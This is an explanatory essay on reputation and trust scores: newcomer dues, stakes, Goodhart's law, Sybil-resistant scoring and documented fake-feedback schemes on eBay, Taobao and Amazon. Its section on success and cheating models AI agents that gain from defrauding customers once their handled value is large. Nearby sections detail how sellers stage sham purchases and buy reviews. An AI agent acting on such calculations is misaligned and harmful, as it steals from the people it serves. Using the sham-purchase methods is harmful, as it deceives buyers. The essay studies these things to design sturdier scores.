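Dues waste value, because a meeting in which an established player cheats a newcomer produces a total payoff of 1 instead of 2. They reduce the average payoff per period from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or 0.947 when α is 0.1. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody can gain by abandoning) can do appreciably better if α is below 0.3, the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes.

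The proof rests on two points. Established players must be better off than newcomers by enough that nobody profits from cheating and starting over. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players, because other ways of making newcomers worse off benefit nobody.

The discount on the new accounts' postcards is a real example of dues. It costs the newcomer money that the buyer saves. By this reasoning, restricting newcomers to small transactions, as in the proposals for graduated authority over AI agents, is less efficient than a discount because it prevents useful trades. However, every meeting in the model has the same stakes, so the model leaves out the main benefit of such restrictions, which is that they limit how much a dishonest newcomer can steal.

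An entry fee can replace dues, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest people who are poor. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one permanent identifier per market. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and certifies the identifier without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other players know that the person can't get a second certificate, but they don't learn the person's name. In the model, this restores almost full cooperation without dues.

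This solution still needs someone to check identities at the start. The ERC-8004 registry gives an AI agent a lasting entry on a blockchain, but *Tempting the Agent* points out that the entry doesn't have to be linked to a person or company that anyone can hold responsible.

### Selling a good name

Some people skip the newcomer phase by buying an account with a good record. In the earlier example, such an account is worth about 27 to someone who would otherwise start today as a newcomer, because it brings five periods of extra income. If good accounts sold for only 5, a cheat would buy a replacement instead of rebuilding, so losing the old record would cost roughly 5 instead of 25.8.

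Friedman and Resnick describe two models of the trade in names, both by the economist Steven Tadelis. In the first, from 1999, skilled owners may sell their names to less skilled ones, which makes a good name less informative but not worthless. In the second, from 2000, the prospect of selling the name gives owners a reason to stay honest until they leave, even when they would otherwise have nothing to lose by cheating. This works only if cheating would show up before the sale. An authority that bans sales removes this incentive. If it allows them, it needs to run new checks when an account changes owner, because the buyer may be planning to cheat.

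### When bad conduct looks like bad luck

A broken lens may mean the seller packed it carelessly or the carrier dropped it. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in 2004 that this kind of uncertainty eventually destroys a false reputation for honesty. In their model, buyers believe a seller may be the kind who always behaves well, and see outcomes that only partly reflect the seller's conduct.

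Once buyers are almost certain that a seller is honest, they blame bad outcomes on luck, so opportunistic sellers can cheat occasionally with little damage to their reputation. But their customers have more bad outcomes than luck alone would produce, so buyers eventually work out that the seller is opportunistic, though this may take years. This result assumes that the seller's character never changes. If accounts can change hands, buyers always have some reason for doubt, and a seller has to keep earning their trust.

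Under the beta score from the previous section, an established seller may lose little at first from a bad outcome. After 300 good outcomes, one bad one lowers the score only from 0.997 to 0.993. If the seller's income rises and falls with the score, a long record leaves room to cheat occasionally.

### When success makes cheating more tempting

So far, *G* has not depended on the seller's score. *Tempting the Agent* models an agent that attracts more business as its record gets better and longer, so it has more future income to protect but also more customers' money it could steal. The agent can stay honest and earn a fee on the value it handles, or it can take a larger share once, then pay a fixed cost and start again with almost no reputation.

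In the model's baseline case, an agent handles value *v* per period, on a scale where the most trusted agent handles 1. It earns a 6% fee on that value and can take 70% of it by cheating. If δ is 0.9 and records change very slowly, a lifetime of honest fees is worth 0.06*v*/(1 − 0.9), or 0.6*v*. Cheating once and starting again is worth about 0.7*v* − 0.045, where 0.045 is the cost of restarting minus the small income that follows. Cheating is therefore worth more than honesty when *v* is above about 0.45. An agent that handles 0.2 should stay honest, since honesty is worth 0.12 and cheating 0.095. At 0.8, cheating is worth 0.515 and honesty 0.48, so the agent should cheat.

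For a more patient agent with a δ of 0.95, honest fees are worth 1.2*v*, so cheating is unprofitable at any size. In general, when records change slowly and there is no stake, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting if the share a cheat can take exceeds the fee divided by 1 − δ. An authority that gives high scorers more freedom should therefore check whether their honest income rises enough to match what they could steal.

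Discipline weakens when cheats can easily open new accounts, but a light penalty on the old account can weaken it even more. A cheat may prefer to keep the old account if the score falls only slightly and the long history survives. In the model's simulations, cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer cases when cheats had to start again from nothing than when they kept part of their reputation.

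These results apply to a simplified agent that calculates perfectly and whose reputation suffers whenever it cheats. The model has not been fitted to data from real agent markets, and it leaves out fake ratings.

### What a stake changes, and what it costs

A stake adds a loss that a cheat can't avoid by changing names. Suppose an order offers the seller in the first example a gain of 60 from cheating. Losing the record costs 25.8, so a stake of just over 34 would be enough if the locked money could earn nothing elsewhere. If it could earn 5% per period, the stake reduces the income from having a good record. Assuming newcomers don't have to post a stake, their disadvantage shrinks, so losing the record costs less and the stake has to be about 44. An honest seller then gives up about 2.2 of the 10 earned each period.

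Stakes can be much cheaper when the sums at risk are small compared with the seller's business. If agents in the δ = 0.9 case from *Tempting the Agent* must deposit 10% of the value they handle and lose a 3% return on it each period, honesty is worth 0.57*v* and cheating about 0.6*v* − 0.045. Cheating is more profitable only if *v* is above 1.5, which is more than any agent handles. The deposit costs honest agents 5% of their fees.

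The cost of locking up money can also make a stake less effective. An honest agent bears that cost in every period, while a cheat loses the deposit once. If the return lost each period is greater than 1 − δ, a larger stake can make cheating relatively more attractive to an agent that handles a lot of business. Still, as long as honest work stays profitable, the model shows no case in which raising the stake turns an honest agent into a cheat, at least when records change very slowly. That might not hold if the stake's cost exceeded the fee. Paying interest on deposits reduces the problem.

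Stakes may also lower the quality of honest work. An agent in the model makes an effort because good ratings bring more business, and a stake makes that business less profitable. *Tempting the Agent* therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

Someone also has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a reason to prefer entry fees, which need no judge. If the judge catches only half of all cheating, a deposit of 44 deters no better than a guaranteed loss of 22. If the judge also wrongly takes the deposit from an honest seller in one period out of 100, the deposit costs that seller another 0.44 per period on average.

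## What does Goodhart's law predict for a score that brings rewards?

A score keeps people honest only if good conduct is the easiest way to raise it. In the models behind Goodhart's law, the damage that rewards do to a score depends mainly on how much gaming varies from person to person, and some of the effort people put into raising their scores also improves their conduct. Rewards therefore don't necessarily ruin a measure, though people often take the law to mean that they do.

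### Where the idea comes from

In the 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the growth of the money supply, because in past data it had moved fairly predictably with incomes and interest rates. The relationships then broke down. In an account reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart concedes that shocks such as the oil crisis might have weakened them anyway, but he was struck that the worst breakdowns came in the measures central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, as a throwaway joke, that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, leaves out his qualifier "tend to".

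The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached much the same view of social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Chicago had elaborate safeguards for counting votes and hardly any for the census, yet people there trusted the census and suspected the vote counts. Campbell argued that this was because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census. He also warned that pressure on a number can corrupt the activity behind it. Some American police forces had to show that they solved a high proportion of crimes, so a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, including some he probably had not committed.

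The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976 that past data record the choices people made under the old policy, and that a new policy changes those choices. A credit scorecard fitted to loans made before a cut-off existed shows how borrowers behaved when they had nothing to gain by reaching it.

### Four ways a score can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people tend to lump together.

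Regressional Goodhart is the effect of luck. Suppose every seller on a site satisfies 95% of buyers. After 20 orders, about 36% of them will have a perfect record, and a marketplace that reserves privileges for those sellers will be rewarding luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The beta score does this by pulling short records towards 0.5. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable. The two claims are compatible, because the correction gives a sensible estimate of how good a seller with 20 perfect ratings is likely to be but cannot identify which sellers were merely lucky.

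Extremal Goodhart occurs when scores move outside the range in which anyone has checked them. A marketplace might find that sellers with 300 orders a month are more reliable than those with 30, and start rewarding volume. But a seller with 20,000 orders a month may no longer have time to inspect anything, so higher volume stops indicating greater reliability. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate, since the change can come with little warning.

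In causal Goodhart, the authority itself breaks the link between the measure and the goal by acting on the measure. Suppose borrowers who use little of their available credit repay more reliably because careful people borrow less. A lender that raises everyone's card limit will lower the proportion of credit in use and raise scores without making anyone more careful.

In adversarial Goodhart, the people being scored pursue their own goals, as when a seller arranges sham purchases. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss the "cobra effect", named after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Similarly, if a marketplace gave points for resolving complaints, a seller could deliberately send the wrong camera strap, apologise promptly and collect the points.

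The choice of remedy depends on this distinction, because better statistics help correct for luck but do little about a seller who adapts to whatever formula the statistician picks.

### How much information gaming destroys

Let *q* be a seller's true quality and *g* the seller's ability to game. Suppose the two are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. The score is

s = q + k × g

where *k* rises with the reward. This form follows from a simple assumption about costs. If each extra point of inflation costs more than the one before, a seller stops when the next point would cost as much as it earns. With quadratic costs, the stopping point is proportional to the reward and to the seller's gaming ability.

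Because *q* and *g* are unrelated, their variances add, so the score's variance is 1 + k². Quality accounts for 1/(1 + k²) of that variance. If both *q* and *g* follow a bell curve, we can also calculate how often the score correctly ranks two randomly chosen sellers, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

| k | Share of score variance that reflects quality | Chance that the better of two sellers has the higher score |
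|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 65% |

If *k* is proportional to the reward, doubling the value of a point in a marketplace where this share starts at 0.5 reduces the share by more than a third. Doubling the value again reduces the share to 0.2.

Gaming doesn't change the ranking of sellers if they all do it equally. If three sellers have qualities of 1, 2 and 3 and each adds 2 points by gaming, they score 3, 4 and 5. A cut-off of 3 that used to admit only the best seller now admits all three, but the authority can raise it to 5. If only the worst seller games and adds 2.5 points, that seller scores 3.5 and outranks the other two, so no cut-off can admit the best seller and keep out the worst.

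Sellers are unlikely to game a score equally, because they differ in skill, in what a better score is worth to them and in their willingness to cheat. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this situation more generally. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about how they would behave if nobody were scoring them. Actions can therefore become less informative to existing observers when additional observers see them too. If banks began lending to eBay sellers based on their ratings, the ratings might become a worse guide for buyers who want to know which sellers pack a lens properly.

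The score is a worse guide to quality if the best gamers tend to be the worst sellers. Frankel and Kartik consider this plausible for fake reviews, since a seller unscrupulous enough to buy them may also skimp on the product. If the correlation between *q* and *g* is −0.5, the squared correlation between score and quality at *k* = 1 is 0.25, compared with 0.5 when *q* and *g* are uncorrelated. At *k* = 2 it is zero, and beyond that a higher score predicts a worse seller. If the correlation between *q* and *g* is +0.5 instead, the squared correlation at *k* = 1 is 0.75.

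### Reacting less than the data suggest

Suppose a marketplace sets each seller's credit limit by multiplying the score by a weight, and wants the limit to match the seller's quality. Before anything depended on the score, a one-point difference in score meant a one-point difference in quality, so a naive analyst would choose a weight of 1. Sellers then start to game the score. In the simplest case, *k* equals the weight, and a one-point difference in score now predicts only half a point of quality in new data. The analyst cuts the weight to 0.5, sellers game less, and new data give an estimate of 0.8. Further rounds give 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at about 0.68, where the estimate from new data equals the weight already in use.

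Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that the marketplace should commit to an even lower weight, using less of the data than looks right. In this example the best weight is about 0.59. Under their formula, the average squared error is 0.289 at that weight and 0.317 at a weight of 0.68. With the naive weight, the error is 1 even after correcting for average inflation, no better than if the marketplace ignored scores and gave everyone the same limit.

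At a weight of 0.68, the marketplace is already making the best use of the data it has, so cutting the weight slightly does almost no harm. The cut also improves the data by reducing gaming. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated, though, the best weight is still always at least about 79% of the weight at which repeated re-estimation settles.

A weight of 0.59 is hard to stick to. Once sellers have adjusted to it, their data would justify 0.74, and an analyst who doesn't know the history will propose raising the weight. Competition adds to the pressure, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores is at a disadvantage to its rivals. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might improve accuracy by intervening in such a market.

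An intermediary can help by giving lenders less detail. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), Ian Ball shows that a coarser score can improve a decision-maker's predictions by keeping the decision-maker from overreacting to features that people distort. *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (2024) models how much data a lender collects. When borrowers can see the amount, the lender chooses to collect less, even if extra data cost nothing, because collecting more would encourage manipulation. When borrowers can't see it, the lender tends to use everything. In that model, a disclosure rule makes the lender's restraint credible.

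Frankel and Kartik also suggest relying less on the facts that are easiest to manipulate. If borrowers can change their credit use more easily than the length of their credit history, a score should shift some weight from use to length. FICO gives amounts owed about twice the weight of history length. The difference may be justified, since amounts owed may predict default much better, but amounts owed are where one would look first for gaming.

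### Cut-offs and predictable gaming

Permissions usually depend on a cut-off rather than a sliding scale. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game. A "Jury" announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant" who knows the rule can spend resources to change the facts before the Jury sees them. The Jury wants to classify the Contestant by the original facts.

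Suppose a lender wants to accept people whose natural score is at least 580. A loan is worth £400 to each applicant, and each extra point costs £20 to obtain without changing the risk of default. Applicants will pay for up to 20 points, so if the cut-off is 580, everyone with a natural score of 560 or more gets a loan. If the lender raises the cut-off to 600, only people who start at 580 or above will find it worth reaching. The lender's decisions are accurate again, but someone with a natural score of 581 now has to spend £380 to get a loan that the lender wanted to give them anyway.

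This remedy also depends on all applicants paying the same amount per point. A good borrower who starts at 585 and has to pay £40 a point will buy at most 10 points and be rejected, while someone who starts at 580 and can use the same tricks more cheaply will be accepted.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn a nearly optimal rule when manipulation costs have a convenient form, roughly one where the starting point and the end point contribute separately to the cost. They also showed that finding the best rule in general is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) finds a similar difficulty for rules that are only locally best, meaning that no small change would improve them. No method can find one quickly in every case unless two classes of problems that computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same.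 These are worst-case results, and actual credit files may be easier.

In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), Christopher Hennessy and Goodhart himself study a lender that fits a formula to clean data and then applies it to borrowers who can manipulate their facts at a known cost. If that cost rises with the square of the shift, a borrower shifts each fact by an amount proportional to its weight in the formula, *b*. Each shift raises the score by *b* times its size, so total inflation is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With the cost scaled so that the shift equals *b*, a single weight of 2 inflates the score by 4 points, whereas four weights of 0.5 inflate it by 1 point in total.

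Statisticians already penalise this sum in a method called ridge regression, usually to stop a formula from fitting the noise in its data. The model provides a second reason to do so. Lasso, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights, is appropriate when manipulation costs rise extremely steeply. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that neither method suits a case where the cost depends on the percentage by which a borrower changes a fact. In that case, the lender should work out how borrowers would respond to each candidate formula and judge its forecasts on the manipulated facts.

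However, the lender has to know the costs of gaming. If it knows them and they are the same for everyone, it can predict the gaming and allow for it, much as the marketplace could raise its cut-off from 3 to 5. If the costs differ between borrowers in ways the lender doesn't know, the score loses information, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight ran a field experiment in Kenya to measure these costs directly.

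### When chasing the score improves conduct

All of these models treat the effort of raising a score as waste. The mathbabe blog post *let them game the model* (2012) objects that under a good model, improving one's score should mean getting better at the thing measured. If teachers can raise their ratings without teaching better, the fault lies with the model, and publishing the formula at least makes the fault visible. The post applies the same argument to the secrecy of credit scores. The argument is persuasive for a measure like on-time payment, where the main way to score well is to pay on time, but weaker where nobody knows how to build a better measure.

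In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan examine whether a better formula exists. In their model, people divide their effort among activities, each activity affects several measured features, and the evaluator chooses how to weight the features. For example, a seller could spend a spare hour packing carefully or arranging sham purchases. Careful packing improves the complaint measure by 3 points and leaves the sales count unchanged. Sham purchases improve the complaint measure by 1 point, by diluting the real complaints, and the sales count by 4. If both features have equal weight, packing earns 3 points and sham purchases earn 5. If complaints have more than twice the weight of sales, packing earns more, so the same selfish seller starts packing carefully.

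But if an hour of sham purchases improved the complaint measure by 4 points, no positive weights would make packing the better choice. The marketplace would need a new feature that sham purchases don't affect. A more complicated formula would not help, because in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, if any reasonable rule can induce the effort an evaluator wants, a simple weighted sum can too.

People also have to understand the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) considers people who only want to pass a cut-off and may not know how the score works or which actions affect it. If the formula is secret, an honest borrower can end up working on the wrong thing.

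People can really improve what a score measures while neglecting what it leaves out. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in 1991 for employees with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the same time or attention, a stronger reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest, and the employer may do better with a fixed wage. eBay can see whether a parcel arrived late, but not whether the seller tested a lens before posting it. A seller working alone might skip the test to catch the day's last postal collection. In a shop where one employee tests lenses and another posts them, rewarding punctuality need not reduce testing.

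Even gaming that improves nothing may carry useful information. A borrower who works out how credit scores are calculated and keeps card balances low for months is probably organised enough to keep track of repayments. Frankel and Kartik find that an authority that cares enough about this ability to game the score should react more strongly to the score, not less. In their simplest case, this applies once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the authority is trying to predict.

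### Mild and severe cases

The variance share describes the average seller, but an authority that hands out privileges cares most about the sellers with the highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the law's effect at the top depends on how often scores differ very greatly from quality. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

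With bell curves and *k* = 1, a seller who scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than the average seller, and one who scores 4 points above is 2 points better. Choosing a higher scorer still gets a better seller on average, but the gain is half the difference in scores.

Now suppose that the quality of 10,000 sellers follows a bell curve and that all are honest except 10, who are of average quality but run networks of Sybil identities that add 20 points to their scores. If the marketplace gives privileges to the top 1,000, these operators make little difference, and the chosen sellers are on average 1.74 points better than the mean. The top 100 are 2.43 points better. The top 10 are all Sybil operators and no better than average, although the 10 best sellers would have been about 3.4 points better. If the operators were worse than average, choosing the top 10 would be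 worse than choosing at random. Quality accounts for 0.71 of the variance in this market's scores, compared with 0.5 in the bell-curve example, so a fairly high overall correlation doesn't show that the top of the ranking is reliable.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign regime, in which extreme quality is more common than extreme error and a high score remains worth seeking out. It concludes from the distributions studied so far that the regime depends mainly on the relative frequency of these extremes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and quality are unrelated. The value of a high trust score then depends heavily on how much one determined person can distort it. Limits on how far any single rater or account can move a score matter most at the top of the ranking.

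### What the data could refute

A rise in average scores after they start to bring rewards proves very little, because every account of Goodhart's law predicts it, and so does the view that rewards improve conduct. It is more useful to measure how well the score still predicts, and to judge how people behave by outcomes they cannot fake.

| What people do | How well the score ranks later conduct | Average conduct |
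|---|---|---|
| Everyone games equally | Unchanged, though cut-offs need to move | Unchanged |
| Some game much more than others | Worse | Unchanged |
| People really improve | Still good | Better |
| Effort moves to measured tasks | Worse for unmeasured tasks | Better where measured, worse elsewhere |

Frankel and Kartik's model would be doubtful if a large increase in the reward left a score just as predictive even though people clearly differed in how much they gamed it. Testing this requires a comparison, because a recession or a change in customers can also make a score less predictive. Goodhart could use monetary measures that nobody had targeted as his comparison, and Campbell could use the Chicago census. For credit scores, researchers can use the history of subprime mortgages to compare loans whose approval depended heavily on the score with loans for which it mattered less.

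Within a single score, the facts that are easiest to manipulate should lose their predictive power first. The length of a borrower's credit history is harder to manipulate than the share of available credit in use, so if length lost its predictive power faster, gaming would be a poor explanation for the loss.

Cut-offs give a sharper test. If people game their scores to pass a cut-off of 580, unusually many should score just above it, and they should default more often than the trend among higher scorers on the same loan terms predicts. If there were unusually many people just above the cut-off but no excess defaults, it would mean that those who raised their scores to pass it had become better borrowers or had always been good ones.

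## Can the transactions behind a score be faked?

A seller can fake a transaction by acting as both buyer and seller. Suppose the camera seller opens a second account and uses it to buy a £20 lens cap from the first. The seller gets the £20 back minus the marketplace's fee, so if the fee is 10%, the fake purchase costs £2. Fifty such purchases cost £100 and add £1,000 of sales to the seller's record. The seller needs only about £20 at a time, because the same money can be reused.

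Weighting transactions by value does little to stop fake sales, because a sham sale of a £900 lens costs the seller only £90 in fees and the seller keeps the lens. The seller does need a supply of buyers who look different from one another, because of rules like eBay's against counting a buyer's repeat purchases in the same week.

### Telling accounts apart

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the paper that gave Sybil identities their name, John Douceur of Microsoft Research examined how many identities one party can hold in a network of strangers. He explains that a member has three ways to learn whether two accounts belong to different people: a trusted agency can vouch for them, the member can test them, or other members can vouch for them.

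A test has to demand something that one party could not do alone. For example, the member could send every account a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute to solve. The member has to test all the accounts at the same moment, because otherwise one ordinary computer could solve the puzzles one after another for any number of accounts. Even then, someone with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 100 people.

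Vouching has similar weaknesses. If a network admits anyone whom 50 existing members vouch for, an attacker who gets 50 accounts in by any means can use them to admit as many more as they like. Even an attacker with a single ordinary computer can get extra identities admitted if the honest members don't all run their tests at once. If there are 1,000 honest members, the attacker can present a different identity to each group of 50 and end up with 20 identities.

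Douceur concludes that a large network cannot keep Sybil identities out unless some authority establishes who is who. Marketplaces have such an authority, but checking identities at registration achieves little if people can sell their accounts afterwards. Taobao reported that it had verified the identity behind more than 90% of its registered buyer accounts, but Xu and colleagues found used Taobao accounts on sale in underground markets for 20 to 50 cents each.

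### Scores that fake accounts cannot raise

An authority that can't keep fake accounts out might still choose a formula that those accounts can't influence. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, ruled out a large class of formulas by proving that every symmetric score is vulnerable to fake accounts, known as Sybil identities. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of transactions or, as the Berkeley computer scientist Traupman puts it, if it stays the same when someone relabels the accounts.

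Suppose a site has ten traders, and Dana has the best record. A dishonest trader opens ten new accounts and has them trade with each other in exactly the same pattern as the real ten. One of the new accounts now has the same record as Dana, with the same kinds of partners, who have the same kinds of partners in turn. A formula that doesn't use account names must give that account Dana's score. A more complex formula of this kind doesn't help, because the attacker can copy whatever pattern earns a high score.

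Cheng and Friedman also showed that some asymmetric scores, which start from a particular participant, resist fake identities. EigenTrust is asymmetric to the extent that it relies on pre-trusted members, which helps explain why colluders' scores rose so sharply in the simulations without those members. *MeritRank* (2022) reports that PageRank, a related score that treats everyone alike, is not Sybil tolerant.

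Maximum flow is the easiest asymmetric score to picture. Each member's good experiences with another member form a pipe whose width is the number of those experiences. A stranger's score is the most water that could flow through the pipes from the member doing the scoring to the stranger.

Dora has made five good purchases from Eli and three from Fay. She is considering buying from Gus, who has made two good sales to Eli and four to Fay. The pipe between Eli and Gus limits the flow through Eli to two, and Dora's own pipe to Fay limits the flow through Fay to three. Dora therefore sees a score of five for Gus.

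Hal has made one good sale to Eli and nothing else. He opens 100 fake accounts and uses each to record 1,000 good purchases from himself. A net feedback score would credit him with 100,001 points, but Dora's score for him is still one. The fake accounts have very wide pipes leading to Hal, but water can reach them only through Hal, after passing through the one-unit pipe from Eli.

In general, the flow cannot exceed the total width of any set of pipes whose removal would cut Dora off from Hal. Fake accounts can only add pipes on Hal's side of the cut. (*Anduin* (2026), a scoring system for markets of AI agents, relies on the pipes next to the buyer, which it assumes an attacker can't alter.) To raise his score, Hal has to sell more to people Dora is connected to, or corrupt one of them. If he bribes Eli to report a hundred good purchases, his score rises to five, the width of Dora's pipe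 to Eli.

This protection limits the score of each fake account but not their combined score, which matters a great deal to an authority. Hal can make each of his fake accounts record a sale to him, which gives each a score of one. If a lender offers £100 of credit per point, Hal can borrow £10,000 through 100 accounts, even though none of them scores more than he does. The lender could close this gap by calculating a single flow to all applicants at once, so that Hal's accounts would have to share one unit, but honest newcomers behind the same narrow pipe would have to share it too.

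So whether a score counts as Sybil-proof depends on how one measures the attacker's gain. *MeritRank* finds maximum flow and two other scores vulnerable under its own definition of an attack, although earlier work had reported them to be Sybil tolerant. Sven Seuken and David Parkes showed in 2011 that scores meeting three particular requirements cannot prevent a strongly beneficial attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* finds that this result no longer holds under more rigorous definitions of benefit, and sets out requirements for resisting such attacks that are stronger than Cheng and Friedman's.

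Maximum flow also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A seller scores zero if nobody connected to Dora has bought from them, however many other buyers were satisfied. An authority that wants one score for everyone could measure the flow from a fixed group of traders it knows well, but this would give sellers who deal with that group an advantage unrelated to their conduct.

A more serious problem is that the trust links between accounts are only as reliable as the transactions behind them. Hal failed because nobody outside his own accounts would report a purchase that never happened, but on large marketplaces strangers do this for a small fee.

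### Feedback for a penny

In 2005, eBay buyers and sellers rated each other after a sale, and both ratings counted towards their scores. Jennifer Brown and John Morgan of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for listings that made sense only as a way to get these ratings. According to the university's summary, *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007), they found 6,526 such listings by 526 sellers between June and December 2005, and 5,127 of them led to a sale.

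More than 80% of the listings offered a nearly worthless item at a fixed price of one cent. eBay charged 25 cents for the listing and 5 cents for the fixed-price option, so the seller lost 29 cents on each sale but gained a positive rating. The buyer also gained a positive rating, for one cent. Brown and Morgan bought a "Positive Feedback Ebook" from three sellers in different countries. The three-page file advised readers to buy 100 almost free items on eBay to reach a score of 100 within days.

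In these staged transactions, buyers did pay a penny and receive a file, so a buyer who praised the speedy delivery was telling the truth. The price was the sign that the sales were staged. A score that ignores the value of orders is therefore especially easy to inflate.

One seller, whom the researchers called the "landseller," posted 304 of these offers in June 2005 and lost $87.64. With a score of 598 and entirely positive feedback, the seller then listed several parcels of undeveloped land at opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000. If buyers paid the same 8% premium for a good record that Resnick and colleagues estimated for postcards, the premium on a single $2,200 parcel would have been $176, about twice what the ratings cost. The landseller received no positive feedback for the land transactions. That doesn't prove fraud, but buyers clearly could not have learned from several hundred penny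 sales how this person would handle a sale of land.

### Hired shoppers on Taobao

The eBay sellers found their partners through eBay. By 2014, sellers on Taobao could hire partners through specialised websites. Xu and colleagues joined five of these sites and recorded their activity every day for two months, counting 219,165 sham-purchase tasks from 11,130 sellers. They also accepted thousands of tasks, noted which shop each one was for, and then withdrew. This let them follow 4,109 shops on Taobao.

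A seller first deposits the price of the goods and a commission with the site, then posts a task. A worker accepts it using an old Taobao account and follows a script. Most tasks asked the worker to imitate real shopping, such as by searching for the product with given keywords, looking at three other shops first, or holding a fake chat with the seller. The worker then pays through Alipay, Taobao's payment service, which holds the money until the buyer confirms delivery. For physical goods, the seller enters a parcel tracking number bought from the site for 40 to 70 cents, but ships nothing or occasionally an empty package. The worker waits a few days to match normal delivery times, then confirms receipt, gives full marks and writes a good review. The site refunds the worker and pays the commission, minus a cut of about 20%.

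The purchase in this scheme is a staged transaction because the payment is real, but the delivery is a fabricated record. Xu and colleagues point out that these purchases differ from genuine ones only in that the goods never arrive, which Taobao found hard to check because outside couriers handled the parcels. Some of those couriers supplied the sites with unused tracking numbers.

Commissions averaged 28 to 38 cents, depending on the site. The task counts and prices that Xu and colleagues give imply that sellers spent roughly $135,000 on commissions and tracking numbers for $3.45 million of sham sales, or about 62 cents per purchase and 4 cents per dollar of sales. On all five sites, workers accepted tasks within five minutes on average.

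The researchers compared the shops that hired shoppers for sham purchases with 4,000 randomly chosen shops that had a similar mix of ages and products. Among clothing shops up to two years old, the median shop that hired shoppers gained 22 to 30 points in four weeks, depending on its age, while the median ordinary shop gained none. The top quarter of shops gained at least 50 to 82 points with hired shoppers and at least 5 to 8 without, which is the basis for the claim that sham purchases raise a score ten times faster. Much of this gain is automatic, since Taobao gives a seller one point for each completed sale with a good rating. The comparison doesn't show whether the shops also attracted more real customers.

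Taobao penalised only 89 of the 4,109 shops (2.2%), resetting their scores to zero or closing them. Some of the others may have been caught after the study ended. But suppose 2.2% is close to the true risk, and 100 sham purchases cost $62 and bring in $200 of extra profit. Under the condition from the first section, the penalty would have to cost the seller more than about $6,300 to make faking unprofitable. A quarter of the shops were less than six months old, and losing a new shop's score costs far less than that.

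During the study, one of the sites launched a service that needed no tasks. The seller handed control of the shop to the operator, who raised its score by an agreed amount without saying how.

| Points added | Fee | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|
| 251 | $96 | 38 cents |
| 501 | $192 | 38 cents |
| 1,001 | $384 | 38 cents |
| 2,001 | $720 | 36 cents |
| 5,001 | $1,200 | 24 cents |
| 10,001 | $2,080 | 21 cents |

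The site advertised delivery in 3 to 13 days. Xu and colleagues identified 12 customers' shops on Taobao and saw their scores rise by 251 or 1,001 points within a day. Taobao reset two of the 12 scores to zero within ten days. The sample is tiny, but the higher rate of detection makes sense because a thousand sales in a day are more conspicuous than three or four a day over months.

The sites had to give strangers a reason to trust each other, which is the problem trust scores are meant to solve. A hired worker could complain to Taobao after the job and demand a second refund, so some sellers accepted only workers who had left a deposit with the site. But the site's operators could steal the deposits, and at least two such sites reportedly disappeared with millions of dollars.

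### Refunded reviews on Amazon

Haitao Xu told William & Mary that he knew of no such problem on Amazon or eBay, but warned that sellers there had the same motives. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) later documented a large trade in fake reviews on Amazon. Sellers advertised products in private Facebook groups, which anyone could find by searching for "Amazon Review". On an average day in 2020, the researchers found about 23 of these groups. Each group averaged 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day, though many people belonged to more than one group.

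A recruit buys the product on Amazon at full price, posts a five-star review and gets a refund through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with an extra payment, which averaged $6.24. Amazon accurately labels the review a "Verified Purchase". The transaction is staged, but the delivery is real, and Amazon can't see the refund, which is the only irregular part.

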